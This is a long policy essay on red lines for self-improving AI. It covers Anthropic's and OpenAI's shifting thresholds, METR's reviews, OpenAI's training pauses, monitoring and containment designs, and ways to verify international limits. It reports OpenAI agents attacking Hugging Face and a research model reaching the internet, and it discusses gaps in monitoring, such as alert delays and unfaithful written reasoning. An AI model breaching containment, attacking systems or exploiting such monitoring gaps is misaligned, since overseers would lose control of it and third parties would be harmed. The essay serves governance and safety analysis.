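Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic argued that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI stop. Anthropic's aim may well be the same as in 2023. But outsiders could tell from the original policy what would happen if the safeguards were not ready, and the new policy leaves much of that to the company's judgement.

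Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October share prospectus as committing the company to embedded evaluators but making other forms of pacing depend on the whole industry. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That would give Anthropic a strong financial reason to avoid any threshold that would halt the work.

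In an amendment to its prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build successors fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. Anthropic was also considering a policy change to preserve human control. This standard is stricter than requiring a person to sign off on a training run, because it also requires human understanding, though stating "no plans" is a weaker commitment than promising not to do it.

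Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and it kept developing new models. On 30 November it adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model to build successors. The wait goes slightly beyond what Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus, because the company adopted it alone, but it is far less than the original policy would have required of a company that was not ready.

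### METR's two reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are meant to show that its models are safe enough for their current uses, so they work much like safety cases. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

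Much of the report's case rested on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the lack of detail in the answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR added that its earlier research gave reason to distrust such answers. It recommended larger surveys and other evidence that could show progress earlier.

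METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This is reasonable evidence about a model that thousands of companies could use, but it would not help a regulator judge unreleased models, which matter most here.

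Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR could not make Anthropic withdraw the report or limit the model, and its verdict led to neither.

METR published its next review on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic that included reading a private version of the August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

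These two findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. The timing is more worrying. If METR's suspicion is right, almost four months passed between the crossing and Anthropic's announcement on 10 November. At twice the pace of progress before AI began to help, developers would cover in that time what used to take about eight months.

### Two versions of the August report

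In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A reader would have concluded that Anthropic was approaching its threshold but had not reached it.

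METR saw a private report that was less certain than the public version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that report was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought it would have been more informative to tell the public that the figure was roughly two than that it was less than two.

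Anthropic's public wording, "not yet", accurately summarized what it believed, because its best estimate was below two and it suspected the true figure was lower still. But the wording left out how unsure Anthropic was, which matters a great deal for an early warning. If a weather service expects a river to peak just below the top of a flood wall but thinks it might well go over, it should not tell residents only that the river will stay below the wall.

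SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's sentence would probably qualify. Liability to investors may have put stronger legal pressure on the company to be candid. American securities law makes a company liable for material errors and omissions in a share prospectus, and Anthropic first announced in amendments to its prospectus that it was about to meet the threshold, and then that it had. This may be a coincidence, since the company's evidence was also changing during those months.

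Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report but did not do so for the August one, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He also notes in his reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### What OpenAI promised to do

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" even with safeguards. The April 2025 version has a similar rule for self-improvement. OpenAI must improve its security at the High level and, at the Critical level, halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

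OpenAI decides what is good enough. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change publicly.

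OpenAI has paused work several times in 2026 but has not attributed any of the pauses to its self-improvement threshold. In July it described one that involved a model trained to work on long tasks. During a limited internal deployment, staff saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company suspended their access and used the failures to build new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

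### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced a longer list of restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives its agents' attack on Hugging Face as one main reason and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity as the other. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

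The account revealed a large gap in OpenAI's earlier precautions. The company had monitored the internal use of its frontier models and its main training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. Small programs inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the monitored model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors.

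If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system may take up to 30 minutes to send the alert, so about an hour could pass before anyone stopped a misbehaving model. The system also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acts.

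OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and prepared Astra for release.

OpenAI stopped part of the work, let some Astra training continue under the new security requirements, wrote stricter safeguards and carried on. That fits its framework, which requires a halt only until the safeguards exist. The Critical level therefore triggers a pause, and OpenAI decides when it ends. The framework has the same rule about halting for self-improvement, so this is the best available guide to what OpenAI would do if a model reached the Critical level there.

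### The second pause

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A month earlier, the company had described new barriers meant to prevent a single breach from opening a path to the internet. The incident shows that OpenAI had resumed frontier training before its containment was reliable. It does not prove that the finished design was bad, because the company was still moving work to the new environments at the time.

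On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers, including OpenAI, would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases but admits that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The rule would move the decision point from a model's release to its training, where it has to be to limit self-improvement.

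On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a revised system with precautions for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment.

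If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. For other problems, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That excludes however long a model could misbehave before anybody noticed and gave the order. Still, a tested off switch would meet part of the Rome Declaration's condition, which asked for the means to monitor and halt self-improving systems.

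### Do voluntary thresholds bend?

The case that companies loosen their rules as the thresholds come near is strongest for Anthropic. It promised to stop on its own while the thresholds for AI research were far off, and withdrew that promise about nine months before announcing that it had met one of them. It also dropped the lower threshold, for automating entry-level research, while models were rapidly approaching it. Its later clarifications ruled out readings under which it would have met a threshold sooner. Each change had an explanation, but a company that wanted to avoid stopping would have made the same changes.

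OpenAI's record fits this account less well. The company paused training twice, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also added monitoring that its written framework had not required. However, an attack, a breach of containment, and evidence about hacking ability prompted these pauses. The pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt training when something has gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that it would stop because its research was advancing too fast.

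The opposing view is that nobody could have written good thresholds in 2023. Axios reports that most of OpenAI's framework dated from that year, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. A company that followed such a document strictly could waste effort on the wrong risks and miss new ones, as OpenAI missed one when it left some training runs unmonitored. Anthropic's old test of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher was also hard to apply, because a model can be far better than a junior employee at programming but much worse at noticing that a project has gone wrong.

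Anthropic's recent behaviour gives this view some support. It let METR examine the evidence, knowing the findings might be embarrassing. It then announced that it had met its threshold, basing this on models it had yet to build. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited for a model that clearly crossed it. Anthropic also keeps old versions of its safety goals in a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal was to build an automated system that found weaknesses in its safeguards as well as outside testers could, and the company completed it in October, almost three months early.

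Both accounts are partly right, because the companies have changed both what they measure and monitor and what happens at a threshold. Many of the changes to measurement and monitoring look like learning. Anthropic's replacement of "entry-level researcher" with a test of overall progress is defensible, and OpenAI's wider monitoring is a clear improvement. Changes to what happens at a threshold are harder to defend as learning. Anthropic concluded that pausing while others continued would hurt it too much and achieve too little, which it could have foreseen in 2023. It did not discover that pausing would fail to reduce the risk from its own models.

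That reasoning may still be correct, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took its place. If so, Anthropic should not have made its original promise, and outsiders should expect other unilateral promises to weaken for the same reason. The argument is also strongest for self-improvement, where a company that stops could fall behind faster than it would by delaying an ordinary product.

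Both companies are still revising their rules: OpenAI is working on a framework to formalise its new safety documents, and Anthropic is considering how to write human control into its policy. If either commits to a specific limit on automated research and gives someone outside the company a say in lifting it, the past year's changes will look more like learning. It will be difficult to see them as anything but an attempt to keep going if the next version moves the threshold further away and lets the company decide what happens when it is crossed.

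## What should happen when the threshold is reached?

Anthropic met its own threshold in November and kept developing new models, and no law required anything else of it. A government that wanted a different outcome would have to decide on the consequences in advance. The main options, from lightest to heaviest, are these:

| Response | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
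| Notifying the government | Officials learn of a danger too late | Whether anyone acts | The developer, which judges what is worth reporting |
| Outside audit | The developer is wrong about its models, or hides something | What follows from a bad report | The auditor |
| Security requirements | Someone steals the model, or it escapes | What the developer itself does with it | A regulator |
| Safety case before work continues | The developer carries on without evidence | How much evidence is enough | Whoever accepts or rejects the case |
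| Licence | Careless developers do dangerous work | Dangers the regulator did not foresee | A licensing authority |
| Cap on compute for automated research | Abilities outrun safety work | Better methods that need less compute | Lawmakers set the cap and auditors check it |
| Temporary halt | The next model is dangerous | Dangers from existing models | A government, or the developer |
| Lasting ban | People lose control of AI that builds AI | Developers outside the ban | A legislature, or the members of a treaty |

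### Reporting, checking and permission

Notification is a small burden on developers, but it doesn't require anyone to act. It is more useful if governments learn from the reports. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends combining red lines with incident monitoring, to learn from real failures where a line needs to move.

An audit lets the government check what a developer reports. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, listed outside testers for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside each company to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But bank supervisors can use a regulator's powers, while his evaluators would mainly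 verify and report.

Security requirements limit who can get hold of a model. They matter early, because a thief would not feel bound by the other rules. They don't stop a developer from using its own model recklessly.

Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof from the auditor, who would otherwise have to find a fault, to the developer, which cannot proceed until its case is accepted. In September, OpenAI proposed something close to this for frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring a safety case at each checkpoint and letting technical staff, as well as leaders, call an emergency pause. It also proposes that Congress give a board of experts the legal power to refuse a new training run.

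A licensing authority can also consider the developer's general conduct and withdraw permission later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training runs when a developer lacks the required protections. One danger of licensing is that a company could tell a court that the government had approved its work. Amodei argues that complying with AI law should not shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that liability is not enough on its own.

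### Slowing or stopping the research

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes how a compute cap might work. A company would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work. If it used its safety compute to improve its models, it would fund the work alone, but its competitors could use the results too. But a company may keep its best methods out of work it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant.

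A cap set as a percentage of compute also weakens with time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that normally spends half its compute on capability research and whose total compute quadruples every year. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would slow research to about a third of its normal speed at first, but after 20 months the 5% would be as much compute as the original half. A regulator would have to keep tightening the cap to hold research compute steady.

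IFP proposes a similar shift of resources, but only after a threshold has been crossed. Companies would move compute and staff to new applications of existing AI, or to making automated research safer.

A temporary halt is simpler. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. But Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month. A halt removes only the first. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face if the model behind them already existed. Companies could also prepare training data and keep looking for more efficient methods during the halt, so progress might jump when it ended.

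Anthropic is now trying a limited pause. Faisal reports that it has postponed the main training run for its next frontier model from November to January, while smaller research projects continue. It has moved more than 100 specialists into safety and security work and will extend the delay if their progress falls short. The delay is a real sacrifice for the company, but Anthropic alone will judge whether the progress is good enough.

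A lasting ban has to cover more than large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires, and that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its initial training. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI. Supporters of limits on training disagree about how large a run to prohibit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

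Some legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bills that would ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In September the American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the ban temporary, but it would last as long as the government failed to produce the safeguards.

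### The bare minimum

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues from China and the West, proposes some of the lighter responses. It covers what developers should do once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. This creates two dangers. People understand less of how each system is made when agents do the work, so they may miss a flaw or sabotage. AI abilities may also improve so fast that a company has a system capable of catastrophic harm before anyone has prepared for it.

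The paper makes four recommendations:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even after AI takes over those jobs.
2. They should have reliable tools for catching agents that seriously misuse the company's compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run or researching weapons of mass destruction.
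3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
4. If rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible, their security should be good enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software.

These four safeguards are the minimum that any developer in this position should have, whatever else a government requires. None of them requires a company to stop, and a company could follow all four and still build something dangerous. They also leave the developer to decide, in practice, which details are critical to safety and which risks are worth reporting.

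The paper takes the phrase "human approval" from the Beijing scientists, who did not say what makes approval meaningful. Its first recommendation suggests that approval is meaningful only if the people who approve a new system understand how it was made and why they should believe it is safe.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training recipe, and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people being questioned may not use AI to answer. Together they must know the design, what the code does and how the work was done, but they need not explain why the model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can. If they fail, work on that piece and any release that depends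 on it must stop until they can pass. A team that keeps failing loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected versions.

This test would be hard for today's laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take true ownership of work done by models. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and, on average, were not significantly faster. If frontier researchers' understanding is weakening in the same way, a developer that waits until full automation to introduce such audits may have few people left who can pass them.

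### Five levels instead of one line

The Economic Observer's scheme has five levels and four gates, and the duties become stricter as the AI's role grows. Routine assistance carries no duties, a licence is required once AI does most of the development, and running the full loop unsupervised is banned.

OpenAI and Anthropic regulate themselves by what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. *当AI开始自己造自己* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that they should break up the self-improvement loop itself. The loop has five steps: finding a weakness, proposing a remedy, carrying it out, judging the result independently, and repeating the process with less and less human help. A regulator could let AI do several of these steps as long as people kept control of another.

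Five principles apply alongside the levels. Developers would keep logs that nobody can alter, report anomalies promptly, give outsiders real access to their models, name the people responsible, and carry more liability insurance at higher levels. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to check the developer. But no insurer could cover the loss of human control over AI, so premiums would reflect only the smaller disasters.

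Someone still has to place each company on the scale. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which suggests Anthropic belongs in the middle. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI was at least a close collaborator in more than 90% of the work. A regulator could use that figure to argue that AI was already doing most of the development and that Anthropic needed a licence.

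### A hard stop or a graded response?

A hard stop is easy to understand. If a company must halt when its progress reaches twice the old pace, its staff, investors and competitors can all see whether it has halted. But so much then depends on one finding. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. If 2.0 would have closed the laboratory, Anthropic's lawyers would have contested every assumption behind the figure, and officials might have hesitated to announce a result that could do so much damage if wrong.

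A graded response lowers the stakes of crossing the threshold. If going from 1.9 to 2.0 meant only an extra audit, a company would have less reason to deny that it had crossed and a regulator would have less reason to delay acting. But a graded response is also easier to weaken a little at a time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is already well short of the one Amodei wants in law. He says the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times, but nothing requires it to. A company's request to shorten a wait from 60 days to 50 would sound reasonable, and the company could ask again the next year.

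Häggström objects to any gradual slowing. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where braking from 90 km/h to 50 does not help a driver who cannot see the edge. But slowing down does help if there are warning signs along the road, because the driver has more time to read them. The case for gradual slowing therefore depends largely on whether the early warning thresholds work, and Anthropic may have taken almost four months to announce that it had crossed one.

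Making the line more precise would not solve the problem. The critique of OpenAI's framework tentatively suggests a halt when AI can write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which takes a good researcher about two months. That is easy to check, but AI might write acceptable papers without speeding up a company's research, or speed it up greatly without writing papers. One researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues thinks that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with an intelligence explosion.

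Companies would be less tempted to deny that they had reached the threshold if the trigger involved no admission of danger. The AI Futures Project suggests that the only models companies use for AI research should be ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The wait would apply to every model, so a company would gain nothing by claiming that its newest one was weak. The rule would also have little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, and a larger effect when progress is fast and the older model is far behind. Amodei's longer wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies could still dispute which models qualify.

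Below the dangerous level, graded duties such as audits and waiting periods work better, because they produce evidence and give companies little to dispute. Once AI could run the whole cycle, a hard stop is better, because a mistake may be impossible to correct. The law should fix both in advance and make them hard to loosen. A regulator could be allowed to move a company to a stricter level immediately, but need an outside body's agreement and published reasons to move it to a looser one. The Economic Observer article itself warns that raising a dam bit by bit works only while the water rises slowly. A graded scheme would have the same weakness if its upper levels were still being negotiated.

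### What would it take to lift a ban?

Several of the calls for limits would allow self-improvement once it "can be done safely". The Rome participants' condition, the means to monitor and halt, is only part of what that would require. A developer would have to make a convincing case that:

- the AI doing the research is not steering its successors towards goals of its own;
- monitoring would catch it if it tried, even if it knew that people were watching;
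- the people in charge understand the important changes;
- they can stop the process and go back to an earlier version;
- all this will still be true of the models that come out of the process.

Self-improving AI differs from most products that need approval. A drug company tests the medicine it intends to sell, but a developer that wants to start a self-improving process can test only the first model, and the danger lies mainly in later models that do not exist yet. The developer would have to show that each generation leaves people able to check the next, or ask for permission before creating each one.

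People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's existential risk at about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be about 42%, which is probably much higher than most people who signed a call for safe self-improvement had in mind. The group proposes this cap because it thinks a full-speed race might carry a 75% risk. It also notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

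Current science could support parts of the case. An inspector can test an off switch by using it, and comprehension audits could show whether people understand the work. A company can test its monitoring by telling an AI to sabotage experiments and seeing whether anyone notices. Researchers have also worked out how a safety case might argue that monitoring and other controls would contain even a hostile model, but Bodkin and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case. There is also no accepted way to establish what goals a model has, and models increasingly recognise tests. A developer could honestly defend a limited, closely watched experiment today, but not an open-ended process.

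Whether a ban would soon produce the missing evidence depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's guesses, the final model's risk starts at 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If a developer puts all its compute into that research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or a little over 17 months in total. If the research is only half as productive, it takes about 34 months, but a rival catches up after 30. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and he may be right, but a government cannot set a date on the basis of his optimism.

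The developer should not be the one to judge whether its AI can be built safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the judgement to a company that would lose a great deal by reaching that conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The AI Futures Project would give several outside assessors the same access as an employee and combine their estimates. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to find low risks, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. These problems are a reason to divide the job. Assessors can estimate the risk and publish their disagreements, but a legislature or an international body should decide how much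 risk to accept on everyone's behalf, because that is a political question.

A ban could also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it, because some facts about self-improvement may emerge only when a system improves itself. The law would need an exemption for small, isolated experiments with outside observers and a fixed number of self-improvement cycles. It should also set out what happens if the evidence never comes. A developer can wait out a ban that expires on a set date, but a ban that stays in force until somebody proves safety may last for decades, and officials will face growing pressure to accept a weak proof.

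## Could the line be enforced on a company or a country that wanted to cross it?

Every response to a crossing, from an audit to a lasting ban, depends on somebody noticing it. A government can search a company on its own territory, read its records and prosecute its managers. It has no such powers over another country, so rival countries that agreed on a red line would need some other way to check on each other.

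### What an inspector would have to detect

Most proposals for international limits count the compute in a single training run, because a large run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks. The strictest is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

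Automated research can stay below both limits. If a laboratory's agents ran 10,000 experiments of 10^20 FLOP each, they would use 10^24 FLOP in total, but each experiment would be only a hundredth of the size that needs approval. The agents' own reading, planning and programming is inference, the running of a finished model, rather than training, and from outside it looks much like a chatbot answering customers.

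An inspector has to find the chips, learn what they are doing, and work out whether people or AI systems are directing the work. Current methods are best at finding chips and worst at telling who directs the work, which most proposed red lines depend on.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Ough (2026) adds in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that they would get desks and access badges, and could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk expressed support within hours. Brakel's description of this as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI having "proposed on-site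 inspectors" is generous.

These evaluators would need the company's permission to be there, and the company could withdraw it. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a team for controlling superintelligent AI in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Other industries have inspectors with legal powers. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and that meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. A similar law for AI could forbid frontier training or large-scale agent work without an inspector on site.

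Resident inspectors would be the best way to enforce a rule about how a company sets up its research. They could check which agents have permission to start a run, watch an approval meeting, and compare the chip-hours the company paid for with the work it declared. A large gap would suggest a hidden project. Inspection could work today in any country willing to require it by law, but it would not reveal a project at a site the inspectors did not know about.

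### Finding the chips

A register of AI chips is feasible because few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. Under the MIRI draft, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

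Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of about 20.2 million to an owner but has located the buildings that house only 15% of them. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million chips might still have no known owner.

A location check can show whether a registered chip is where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from less than about 750 km away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to locate its chips. But customers could choose whether to install it, and a country hiding chips would presumably decline.

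Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's consent, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one study that *How to Catch a GPU* cites, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The last column below assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and is in use 40% of the time.

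| H100-equivalent chips | Power | What gives the site away | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Its size and power supply | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and supermarkets have similar chillers | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |

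A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the MIRI limit in a month. The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a state might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may detect more than these public estimates suggest.

Spreading the chips out is another way to hide them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find well-guarded or underwater data centres, and that developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. It suggests checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at plants. Documents from suppliers of cooling and power equipment could also expose an undeclared building.

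### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use cameras to check that nobody moves them, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. The International Atomic Energy Agency already watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off, which is crude but reliable.

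Large training runs need much faster connections between chips than inference does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore considers slow connections a promising way to block large training runs while allowing inference, though it lists many drawbacks. One that matters a great deal for self-improvement is that much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which does not require such fast connections. The agents doing the research would not need them either.

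Monitoring built into the chips could be less intrusive than giving inspectors physical access. But in late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure versions were two to five years away, and they knew of no significant progress over the previous year. Brakel wants governments to invest more in this technology so that it is ready for a future agreement between the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to check what an existing model is working on than to check whether someone is training a new one. They thought this was tolerable because, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by working on their own. That assumption no longer holds, since Anthropic estimates that a year later Claude led about a quarter of its research and development. A treaty that froze training today would leave models capable of AI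 research running in approved data centres. Inspectors would have to examine what those models were working on, which would expose trade secrets and customers' private data.

### Whistleblowers and spies

People can report what a camera cannot show, such as whether a manager understood the proposal they signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. An intelligence agency would also notice if a group of well-known researchers all stopped publishing and changed employers.

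Automation makes whistleblowing a less reliable way to detect violations. A secret project that once needed 500 researchers might need only 20 if agents did most of the work, and a group that small is easier to screen for loyalty and monitor. Whistleblowing is also much riskier in some countries than in others. A researcher who could resign and talk to a newspaper in the United States might go to prison for doing the same in China.

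| Method | Does it work today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Feasible, but needs the manufacturers' cooperation | Misses chips already sold |
| Location checks | Partly | Owners can refuse or tamper |
| Satellites | Yes, for large sites | Poor below about 10,000 chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes, with legal access | Covers only known sites |
| Monitoring in hardware | Not securely | Years of development remain |
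| Resident inspectors | Yes, if a law requires them | Cannot see projects elsewhere |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Yes, but unpredictably | Small, loyal teams |

A government could probably enforce a red line on a large domestic company with methods that already work. Against a rival state, those methods would make a very large secret project risky but could not rule out a modest one.

### Sixteen chips and the draft treaty

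The MIRI draft tries to leave so little unmonitored hardware that cheating would be impractically slow. Its main limits are:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** no training runs. This is less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only with training methods from an approved list.
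- **Above 10^23 FLOP:** no further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- **More than 16 H100-equivalent chips together:** only in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen chips at 10^15 operations a second and 40% use perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, in about 18 days, and 10^24, above which runs are banned, in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% use and lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed. On either set of assumptions, a small group could secretly do a run that needed approval within weeks, but a banned run would take years.

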